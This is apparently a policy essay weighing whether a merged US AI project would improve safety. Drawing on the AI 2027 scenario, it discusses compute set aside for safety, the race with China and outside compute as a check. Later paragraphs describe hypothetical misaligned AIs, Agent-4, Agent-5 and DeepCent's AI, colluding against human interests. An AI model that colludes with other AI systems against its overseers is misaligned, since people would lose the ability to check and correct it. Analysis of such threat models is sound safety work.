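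A merged project could devote a very large amount of compute to safety. OpenBrain devotes 3% of its compute to safety in the scenario with close rivals, and Elaris devotes 20% after absorbing OpenBrain. At the end of 2025, 3% of OpenAI's compute would have been about 50,000 H100e, and 20% of the five labs' compute would have been 1.2 million, over twenty times as much. If it set that much aside, the merged project would lose only about two of the eleven months it had gained. Even if it devoted 70% to safety, it would have about as much left as OpenAI had in total.

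Extra compute doesn't improve safety proportionally. Some safety research needs large experiments, but some mostly needs time for people to think, and twenty times the chips wouldn't make them think twenty times as fast. The merger would help safety more by letting the project wait than by giving it more chips.

The project might not choose to wait. In the AI 2027 ending without a merger, China falls three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees. A longer lead makes slowing down less dangerous, but it also makes victory look closer. In the ending with a merger, some people beg for more time once OpenBrain has built a superintelligence, but the company presses on to even more capable designs because DeepCent is close behind.

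A merger would also do nothing about the race with China, and might intensify it. In AI 2027, China considers going to war over the merged project's compute advantage. A project that had gained eleven months over OpenAI could lose them if China responded by pooling its own chips or attacking the project's data centres.

Labs could slow down without merging. IFP suggests that the government identify the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and, once labs pass set thresholds, encourage them to move compute from that work into safety research or wider use of existing AI. It also recommends extending America's lead through tighter export controls and better protection against theft. None of its 23 recommendations calls for a merger, and it lists the concentration of power in a leading company among the risks of automated research. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would support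 managing the pace of AI development. If the labs could agree on how to do this and check that the others complied, they could get much of the benefit of a slower pace while remaining separate. Those conditions would be hard to meet, since each lab would gain by continuing in secret.

### Compute outside the project

A project with 38% of the world's running compute would leave 62% outside, but much of that 62% would be no help in checking a misaligned system. A bank, for example, could use its chips to test the project's AI for hidden goals only if it had a good enough model and people who knew how to use it. Most companies with AI chips have neither.

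Many chips outside the project might also run its models. In the AI 2027 ending without a merger, Agent-5 becomes available to the public in 2028, and businesses and government offices across the country come to depend on it. If a merged project sold access to one leading model, cloud companies could serve it from their data centres, and their compute would increase its reach instead of limiting it.

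Compute controlled by a rival AI isn't necessarily a check either. DeepCent's AI understands in early 2028 what Agent-5 is doing, but it is misaligned too and makes a deal with Agent-5 against people's interests. In the scenario with close rivals, the leading Chinese AI works with Agent-4 almost as soon as they meet. China's 5% to 15% of world compute would balance an American project only if China's own AI were under control.

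Outside compute could act as a counterweight only if its operators had a capable, separately trained model, enough reason to trust it, and the authority to act within days. At the end of 2025, the four labs other than OpenAI had such models and 27% of the world's running compute. A merger would put all of that inside the project. If DeepMind were left out, 10% of the world's compute and a model that could compete with the project's would stay under separate control, but the project would lose about three of its eleven months.
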